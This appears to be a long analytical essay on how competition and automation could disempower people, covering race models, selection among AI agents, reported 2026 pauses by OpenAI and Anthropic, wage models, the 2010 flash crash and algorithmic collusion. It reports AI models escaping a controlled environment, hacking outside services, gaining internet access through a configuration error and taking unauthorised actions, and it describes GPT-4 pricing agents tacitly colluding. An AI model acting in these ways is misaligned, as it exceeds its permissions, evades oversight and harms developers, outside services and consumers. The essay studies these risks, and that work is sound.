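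The model assumes that only the first team can win the prize, that precautions slow teams down, and that there is no outside authority. Participants in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, questioned the last two assumptions because developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all, and a fuller model might include a government regulator. The percentages also describe one sudden disaster at the end of a race. A slow catastrophe has no such endpoint, so firms have more time to respond to each other, as in the repeated version of the two-firm game.

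### Selection among AI systems

Firms might end up with harmful AI systems even if nobody calculates payoffs. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection applies wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems will probably meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones, and copy designs that do well.

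The argument then rests on the premises that competition will weaken deliberate safety measures enough for selection to become a dominant force in AI development, and that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Selfish behaviour here means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

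One company might instruct its AI agent never to break the law, while another instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, a system that is tightly integrated into daily operations is more likely to stay in use than a self-contained one because it is harder to switch off.

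The three conditions are so easy to meet that meeting them proves little on its own. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and competition among browsers mostly helped users, who abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure. Selection favours different traits depending on who is choosing and what they can check. Buyers will favour honest AI systems if they can test for honesty, but otherwise they may favour systems that merely seem honest. The argument is strongest where customers cannot judge what they are getting, or where somebody else bears the harm. Hendrycks also accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that drives selection.

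### Whether an aligned firm would turn on its owners

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano asked where exactly a firm run by aligned AI would act against its own shareholders. Such a firm would have no reason to value production for its own sake. It would automate, trade and invest as efficiently as any other firm, then use the proceeds as its owners wished. If things were going badly, an aligned chief executive could explain this to the board. If food or oxygen ran short, the firm could put as much effort into securing them as other firms put into building factories.

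Christiano also thought that competition was too weak to force firms to abandon people. He estimated that if one investor saved 95 per cent of their income while everyone else saved 99 per cent, that investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half in the time the economy took to grow 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a very rich economy little, so firms that paid for it could survive.

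Critch answered with a story about a company whose automated chief executive meets regularly with the board of directors so that they can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without them. It warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Critch added that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls can build up. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

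Christiano disagreed, replying that a system that keeps its directors content from day to day while drifting ever further from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. Carl Shulman argued that aligned AI advisers would warn governments about the danger, and that the few states powerful enough to force a slowdown would have strong reasons to do so. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, during this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single party at no more than about 3 per cent.

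Rohin Shah thought the story needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and stops being plausible if people largely fix either one. The two-firm game supports this view. The owners lose 2 units each to competition, but nothing in the game makes a firm act against them. As Christiano says, Critch's story can reach its end only if the firms' AI systems also stop doing what shareholders want. Competition can explain why directors would stop checking those systems and keep using them.

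However, Christiano's objection applies only to shareholders. A firm that served its owners perfectly could still pollute a river or bid up the price of land, and people without shares would have no claim on its profits.

### Whether competitors ever hold back

The one-off version of the two-firm game predicts that no firm will accept a cost for safety, whatever its competitors do. In 2026 OpenAI accepted such a cost twice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its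 largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI reported that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated, in a rare disclosure, that its monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents tried to breach the new defences and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says it accepted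 a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

Anthropic also held back, though less clearly for safety reasons. *Axios* (2026) reports that it suspended some cybersecurity tests and high-risk training environments after its models took unauthorised actions, and later resumed most of the work under closer monitoring. It also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but InfoCom reports that it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

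The pauses show that competition does not determine everything a developer does, but they were short and partial. The first covered only some aspects of training, as Fortune noted, and smaller-scale training was under way by the time OpenAI announced it. In early September, between the two pauses, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most powerful model, as УНІАН's *OpenAI призупинила навчання новітніх ШІ-моделей через втрату контролю над ними* reported. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, also allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than that developer, but it could keep that promise while lowering its own standards.

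Competition can sometimes raise standards instead. After Anthropic promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, but thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that these fell short of Altman's promise. thezvi credits the company with acting when nobody forced it to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the agreements more to political pressure, since OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments under an accord with the White House.

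Governments face a similar choice. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that states increasingly want the most powerful systems for national security and competitiveness. If so, each state has a reason to resist rules that might leave it behind, as countries do in Critch's version with the automated banks. But governments have not simply given in to that pressure. Besides the White House accord, US lawmakers stepped up their efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, quoted by ITPro, accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

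OpenAI now wants common standards, so that developers who take more precautions are not at a disadvantage. This is what one would expect from a firm in the two-firm game, which earns more if both firms keep oversight than if both drop it, but loses heavily if it alone keeps it. The race model does not count against openness about precautions, because the knowledge that increases danger in that model is knowledge of rivals' capabilities.

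Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that its engineers could see and that threatened the company with lawsuits and a damaged reputation. A developer whose products slowly reduced other people's wages or political influence might face no such incident, and so would have much less reason to stop.

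## An economy that needs fewer people

Wages can fall for years without any incident that would make a developer pause. Lower wages reduce people's influence over what the economy produces as well as their living standards, because most people have that influence mainly through earning and spending money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take this influence away without anybody intending it, and that strong economic growth could hide the loss.

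### How wages give people influence

Wages pay for most of what people buy, and what people buy guides what firms produce. To see what happens if AI breaks this circle, suppose a simple economy produces goods worth 100. Workers receive 60 and spend all of it, while business owners receive 40, spend 10 on consumption and invest 30. The labour share is 60 per cent and consumers buy 70 per cent of output, as in the US figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Then AI raises output to 150 and halves the wage bill to 30. Owners now receive 120, spend 20 on consumption and invest 100. All the output is still sold, but consumers buy only a third of it. The rest is data centres, power stations and other equipment.

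If nobody had a job, owners and other businesses in this example would still buy goods, so production need not collapse, but it would serve workers much less. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may lose influence over the remaining spending as firms let AI choose staff, suppliers and investments, and shoppers follow its recommendations.

Besides competition between firms, Kulveit and colleagues describe three pressures to replace workers with AI. First, AI is easier to expand. A firm that wants another good accountant must find someone with years of training, but it can copy an AI accountant for the cost of the computing power. Second, regulation favours AI, because employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security for human workers, and AI has few equivalent rules. Third, expectations can bring automation forward. Students who expect AI to take over translation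 will not train as translators, and firms that expect the same will not train them. The resulting shortage gives firms a reason to use AI even where a well-trained person would have done better.

Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity. If output in the example grew to 1,500 and workers received 120 from wages, shareholdings and public payments, their income would be double what it was at the start, but their share of total income would have fallen from 60 per cent to 8 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as huge computing facilities performing calculations that no person understands or needs.

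Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, or if firms stopped supplying goods that too few people could afford. A network of farms, warehouses and refrigerated lorries is expensive to maintain, so it needs many customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect such losses to be gradual and uneven. Entertainment, for example, might stay cheap and plentiful while food and housing became unaffordable.

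Which of these happens depends on how far wages fall and on what other income people have.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by the computing power a machine would need to do them. In the model, people can do any task, but machines can do only those below a threshold, which rises as AI improves. The tasks complement each other, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

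Simple numbers make their equations easier to follow. Let *K* be the amount of machinery and *Φ* the share of tasks that machines can do, and set the supply of labour to 1. If tasks are moderate complements (with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output is *Y* = 1 / [*Φ*²/*K* + (1 − *Φ*)²] and the wage is *Y*²(1 − *Φ*)². With *K* = 9, automation has the following effects.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
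|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the others, and each hour of human work becomes more valuable because more machine output depends on it. The wage peaks when machines can do just under 70 per cent of tasks, then falls as the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. At 90 per cent, people are no scarcer in the tasks that only they can do than machines are in the rest, so an hour of human work earns no more than an hour of machine work. By then the wage has fallen by more than three-quarters from its peak, even though machines still can't do a tenth of all tasks.

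More machinery can delay the fall in wages. If *K* were 99 instead of 9, the wage at 90 per cent automation would be about 30, because labour would again be scarce. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment adds machines compared with how fast automation spreads. But once machines can do everything, the wage in this example is 1 however many machines there are, because any of them can replace a person.

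Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race.

| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise almost in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
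| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the values Korinek and Suh chose, the wage starts at about 1.40 units and collapses to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. But the fully automated economy settles into growth of 18 per cent a year.

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine old tasks, so if machines can do those tasks, they can do the new jobs too. This is their reply to the objection that new technology has always created new jobs. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before chatbots existed. Their argument is plausible for work that requires only skill, but less so for jobs that people value because a person does them.

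The results also depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. But if AI speeds up research, all incomes rise, including wages. The model is best read as a warning that rising wages are weak evidence of safety, since workers can do very well until shortly before wages fall.

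### How falling wages could reduce investment

In Korinek and Suh's model, one household supplies all the labour and owns all the machinery. The household gets richer even as wages collapse, and keeps investing. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) instead assume that people work when young, live on their savings when old and leave nothing to their children. If wages fall, each new generation can save less, and the economy ends up with less capital.

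Their model has two products. Corn, which stands for goods that machines can make, requires capital and computer code. Prayers, which stand for personal services, require human labour. Workers who write code can also provide prayers. At first, code lasts only one period, so programmers must rewrite it all each time. Then a technological advance lets 70 per cent of it survive into the next period.

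Because code now lasts, it is worth more. Programmers' pay rises, workers leave the prayer business to write code, and the economy booms. But old code accumulates and competes with new code, so demand for programmers falls. They return to the prayer business, and prayers become much cheaper. The young then have less to save, and some of their savings buy rights to old code instead of new machinery. Eventually the economy has over 50 per cent more code but 65 per cent less capital.

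The outcome depends heavily on how much the young save. They save 20 per cent of their resources in the simulation with falling incomes and 85 per cent in the other, with everything else the same.

| Change from the starting level | Young save 20% | Young save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages at their peak | +7.6% | +20.5% |
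| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Capital in the long run | −65% | −35.8% |

In the low-saving case, the generation that is young when the technology improves gains the equivalent of 14.2 per cent in lifetime welfare, while those born in the long run lose 16.5 per cent. Labour's share of income falls from 75 to 57.5 per cent. The better technology makes later generations poorer even though everyone acts rationally.

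The decline is very slow. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so the boom peaks about a generation after the advance, and six periods take roughly two centuries. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), by three of the same economists, also found that harm is more likely when saving is low. In some of its simulations, small improvements in robots made people worse off in the long run but large ones made them better off.

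The two models differ mainly over inheritance. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff argues that most people spend what they own before they die, and criticises models in which families pass on their gains to descendants who can no longer earn much. If families did pass on their wealth, scarce capital would earn higher returns and families would save more, which would prevent the decline.

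The truth is probably between these assumptions. Many people leave little wealth when they die, but the largest fortunes are usually passed on, and companies invest their own profits. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. That money does not come from young workers' savings. Plentiful investment owned by a small group therefore looks more likely than a shortage of investment.

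### What has happened to pay and jobs so far

The US labour share fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) series began in 1947. It had averaged about 55.6 per cent during the 2020s, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues' 60 per cent figure comes from a different data series, so the gap between 60 and 53 does not measure a fall.

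The decline began long before firms used chatbots, so AI can explain only part of it. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) also attributes it to weaker trade unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad. Real hourly compensation still rose by 1.0 per cent over the year to the third quarter, so workers received a smaller share of a growing total.

Firms are producing more without adding many hours of work. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output rose at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the third quarter while hours worked rose by 0.1 per cent. Layoffs hardly changed in September, and job openings increased. Early automation might look like this, but Luck, in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, doubts that technology caused the recent productivity gains. Productivity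 grew by just 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026 on a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using existing workers and equipment more intensively. UA.News cites an estimate that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by more than a million since January 2025, so tougher immigration policy may also explain some of the weak job growth.

National totals could hide losses in the occupations where AI is most useful. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such losses in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

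They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

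Most of the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Losses were largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid. Experienced workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, perhaps because AI is better at reproducing textbook knowledge than skills that people learn on the job.

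Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for differences in education between occupations, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs.

Unemployment figures are less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a US government survey to study the summer of 2026, when they thought AI might first be common enough at work to affect new graduates. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

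Both findings could be correct. A graduate who would have become a programmer may now work in a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. The graduate loses income and experience, but an employer still needs their work. So far, the evidence fits a change in who gets which job much better than it fits an economy that no longer needs people.

### Whether people will always have work to sell

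Economists have an old reason to expect that people will keep finding work. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one should spend its limited time on what it does best. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or prepare 100 tax returns in an hour, while a person can write one report or prepare two tax returns. A return takes the AI as long as a report but takes the person only half as long, so it makes sense for the AI to write reports and for the person to prepare tax returns.

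The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee a living wage. The AI could prepare the person's two tax returns in 72 seconds. If an hour of the AI's time costs $10, those 72 seconds cost 20 cents, so nobody has a reason to pay the person more than that for an hour's work. Everyone in Korinek and Suh's model keeps working after wages collapse, but they earn only what a machine would earn in their place. Kotlikoff compares people with horses. The United States had 25 million horses a century ago and has fewer than 7 million now. Horses could still work, but in most cases their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding and stabling them. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, but these are sources of income and power other than wages.

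A stronger objection is that some tasks will remain beyond AI and delay all the others. Programming, for example, still needs people even though AI has taken over much of the work. AI wrote 25 per cent of Google's new code in 2024 and 75 per cent by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). But at Google DeepMind, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human contribution in September 2026, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The article adds that people remain essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training has gone wrong. People also check every change before release.

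The share of changes that DeepMind's staff delegated completely to AI rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. If it kept rising by the same amount each month, it would pass 50 per cent in about three and a half years, though it could easily speed up or stall. DeepMind's October report found no significant acceleration in its research, but Mathur reports that by late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was attributing the company's recent progress to AI's help in building new models.

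Bottlenecks protect wages only if they provide enough work. In the earlier table, wages have already fallen to the machine's level when a tenth of all tasks are still done only by people. Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills and find that a shrinking group of "superstars" could earn ever more while most people's labour loses its value. Society could choose to reserve some work for people. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) includes such choices among the reasons a long tail of human tasks might survive. Judging by the model, reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, could keep wages growing even if machines were able to do them.

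Checking the work of AI might also provide many jobs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes producing things cheap, the scarce resource will be people who can tell whether the result is right and take responsibility for it. They doubt that this role will last without deliberate effort. People learn to check audits or legal contracts by doing junior work, which firms are automating. When senior staff write down what they know, they give developers material for training AI to replace them. Firms also have an incentive to skip the checks, because they keep the profit from fast deployment while others bear much of the harm from mistakes.

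This argument is theoretical, but the payroll data fit its prediction. Employers are hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, and little has changed for experienced ones. If this continues, experienced workers may be secure for another decade while the supply of people who could replace them runs out.

### Whether income from capital would be enough

People who lose their wages could still live on dividends, rent and interest, and Korinek and Suh's figures imply that they might not need much capital. In their fully automated economy, capital earns 50 per cent a year, or 40 per cent after wear and tear. A worker whose wage fell from 1.40 to 0.5 could make up the difference by owning capital worth about 2.3 units, or 1.6 years of the original wage. The average person in the model starts with twice that. Returns this high are a product of the chosen numbers, but people can be rich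 without wages if they own the machines that do all the work.

People who own no capital would fare worse than the average. They would lose nearly two-thirds of their income, and it would be hard for them to start saving after their wages had collapsed. Capital income protects living standards only if people acquire capital before they need it, or if governments give it to them.

It is less clear that owners would keep their influence. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that owning capital does not preserve power. The decline of the British aristocracy supports this view. At the end of the nineteenth century, many aristocrats still owned large estates but had lost much of their political power to people who ran factories, unions and mass parties.

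Shareholders can vote for directors, sue them or sell their shares. These rights are useful only to someone who can tell when a company is being run badly, and only if courts enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues think financial markets may become too fast for human participants, and AI-run businesses too complex for them to understand. They also say some AI systems might in effect own themselves, in which case no human shareholder would receive their profits.

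Christiano argued, in reply to Critch, that an aligned AI manager would have no reason to turn on its owners and could explain to them what was going wrong. This argument works if the manager is aligned, and such a manager could leave shareholders better informed than they are today. But the argument also assumes that the state will keep protecting property. Pensioners already live comfortably without working, and in most rich countries their savings are safe. However, they live among workers who expect to retire too, under governments that need those workers' taxes.

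## Crashes, collusion and shared errors in automated markets

People who live on their savings depend on financial markets, where computer programs now make many of the decisions. These programs can do harm in combination even when each one works as its owner intended. They can trigger one another's sales, keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, or all make the same mistake at once because they run on the same model.

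### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary.

The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Worries about Greek debt had already pushed the Dow Jones index down by about 2.5 per cent by 2:30 p.m. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had also shrunk, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

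At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in shares. An earlier sale of the same size, which combined manual trading with several algorithms, had taken the company more than five hours. This time it finished in about 20 minutes, using one algorithm set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

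Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Their rapid trading raised the volume, and the fund's algorithm responded by selling faster. For example, if traders passed an extra 10,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell about 900 more in the next, even though no new buyer had appeared. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

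Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by another 1.7 per cent, and unfilled buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased, buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover. The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising.

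By then the selling had spread to individual shares, because traders who bought cheap E-mini contracts were selling the matching shares. Many firms' programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of the shares. With so few buyers left, sell orders were filled at placeholder prices at which nobody had expected to trade. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level.

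In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that together these never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Even with the slower market makers included, the total never passed 6,000, so these firms could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. While prices were falling, the high-frequency traders traded as they had on the previous three days, passing contracts on within moments. This does little harm when other buyers are waiting.

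The 35,000 contracts the fund sold before the pause made up less than half of what long-term sellers sold in those 13 minutes. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Extra selling from any source would have fed the same loop, so neither fact changes the mechanism much.

### Tight coupling

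The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, called accidents of this kind "normal" because two features of a system's design make them likely. The first is complex interaction, which means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where the output of one part goes straight into another and leaves people little time to step in. A factory that needs parts delivered every hour is tightly coupled to its suppliers, and keeping a week's supply in stock would loosen that coupling. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies Perrow's theory to financial markets.

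In the flash crash, fast traders bought what the fund sold. When they resold it, they added to the trading volume, which determined how much the fund sold next. Nobody designed this loop, and it did most of its damage in less than five minutes.

Perrow also argued that safety devices can make such systems more dangerous by adding new interactions. Min and Borch find this in the flash crash of 2010. The New York Stock Exchange's computers were running several seconds late, and many trading programs stopped because their data might be wrong. Other orders went to the rival exchange Nasdaq, whose systems then struggled with the volume. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped together, hardly anyone was left to buy.

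### What circuit breakers can do

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far too fast. The pause gives people time to check their data and buyers time to notice a bargain. After 2010, US regulators extended circuit breakers to individual shares and funds. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* describes the rules in force in 2015. Trading in a share or fund stopped for at least five minutes if its price moved more than 5 per cent outside its recent range, or 10 per cent near the opening or close, and did not return within 15 seconds.

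The rules faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when investors were worried about China's economy. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) found that the E-mini had dropped to its permitted limit, 5 per cent below the previous close, before the stock market opened. It counted 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, many of which stopped trading repeatedly. These funds hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* traced the funds' halts to a surge in trading and a shortage of firms willing to take the other side.

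The breakers tripped as intended, but some slowed the recovery. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reported that one exchange's narrow price bands limited how quickly funds could rebound after a halt. Exchanges also differed in when and how they responded, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). Halting a stock can also spread uncertainty to the funds that hold it, because pricing a fund requires current prices for the shares inside it.

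The five-second pause in 2010 worked much better. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, so the pause stopped everyone at once, and it gave traders the time they lacked. If the companies in the index had really lost their value, the price would have kept falling when trading resumed.

### Collusion without an agreement

In the repeated version of the two-firm game, each firm keeps human oversight because the other would respond if it dropped that oversight. The same kind of threat can keep prices high. If every price cut provokes another, neither firm gains by cutting, and customers pay more even though the firms have never spoken to each other.

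Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning programs can arrive at this arrangement on their own. In their simulation, two firms sell similar products and each uses a program to set its price. Each program chooses among 15 prices and remembers only what both firms charged in the previous round, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation, which makes 3,375 estimates. After each round, it adjusts the estimate for the price it just charged towards the profit it made plus the value of the situation it is now in. It picks many prices at random at first, and later nearly always picks the price with the highest estimate.

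Suppose both programs charge a high price and A tries a lower one. A's profit jumps for one round, but B loses customers, and its estimates come to favour cutting its own price in that situation. A's profits are then poor for the next few rounds, which lowers its estimate of what undercutting is worth until it falls below the estimate for leaving the price alone. The programs' tables end up encoding a punishment for undercutting, even though the programs have no concept of punishment.

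On a scale where 0 is the profit under normal competition and 100 is what a single monopolist would earn, pairs of programs typically reached 70 to 90. The average was 64 with three firms and 56 with four. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices rose to roughly their earlier levels over the next several rounds. This response distinguishes collusion from a mere failure to learn to compete.

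Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far too long for a shop to experiment on its customers. Language models remove that obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. GPT-4 received the recent history of prices and profits and could write notes to itself for later rounds. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

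Pairs of GPT-4 agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on those prices, which were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they said that a lower price usually sells more. In their notes, the agents cited the risk of a price war as a reason not to cut prices. A shopkeeper could write either set of instructions in good faith, and a competition authority reading them would find nothing improper.

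Financial traders can collude by trading too little. A trader who knows that a share is underpriced makes money by buying it, but every purchase pushes up the price and reveals some of that knowledge. Several such traders would earn more if they all bought cautiously. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates markets in which learning programs hold this kind of private information. The programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing, while prices became less informative and other investors found it harder to trade.

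The programs reached this outcome in two ways. When random trading was light, they responded to suspicious price movements by trading aggressively for a while, much like the response to a price cut in the shop example. When random trading was heavy, they all became too cautious without any threat, because they learned the same way: a program that bought aggressively and lost money through bad luck rated the strategy lower and rarely tried it again. Regulators who look only for threats would miss the second case. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes later work by Dou and Goldstein on how well-informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

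The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to them around 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore identified likely adopters by looking for stations that abruptly began changing prices more often and reacting to rivals faster. Margins rose by about 9 per cent at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but did not rise at those without. In areas with two stations, margins rose by about 28 per cent if both had adopted, and not at all if only one had.

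That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps stations predict demand, since a lone station would benefit from that too. The increase also began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as it would if the programs needed time to learn. But Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software and could not see how it worked, so their study is strong evidence that competition weakened but only indirect evidence of punishment. The cost to any one driver is small. If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise in that margin adds just over €1 to the price of a 50-litre tank.

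### When many firms make the same mistake

Markets usually survive individual mistakes because other firms can profit by trading against them. This protection depends on firms making mistakes at different times. Suppose 100 investment firms each misread the market on 5 per cent of days and sell heavily when they do, and the market can cope if fewer than 20 sell at once. The table compares three arrangements, each with an average of five mistaken firms a day.

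| Arrangement | Chance that 20 or more sell on a given day | Chance that more than half sell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 firms err independently | About 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| Five models, each shared by 20 firms | 23% | 0.12% |
| One model shared by all | 5% | 5% |

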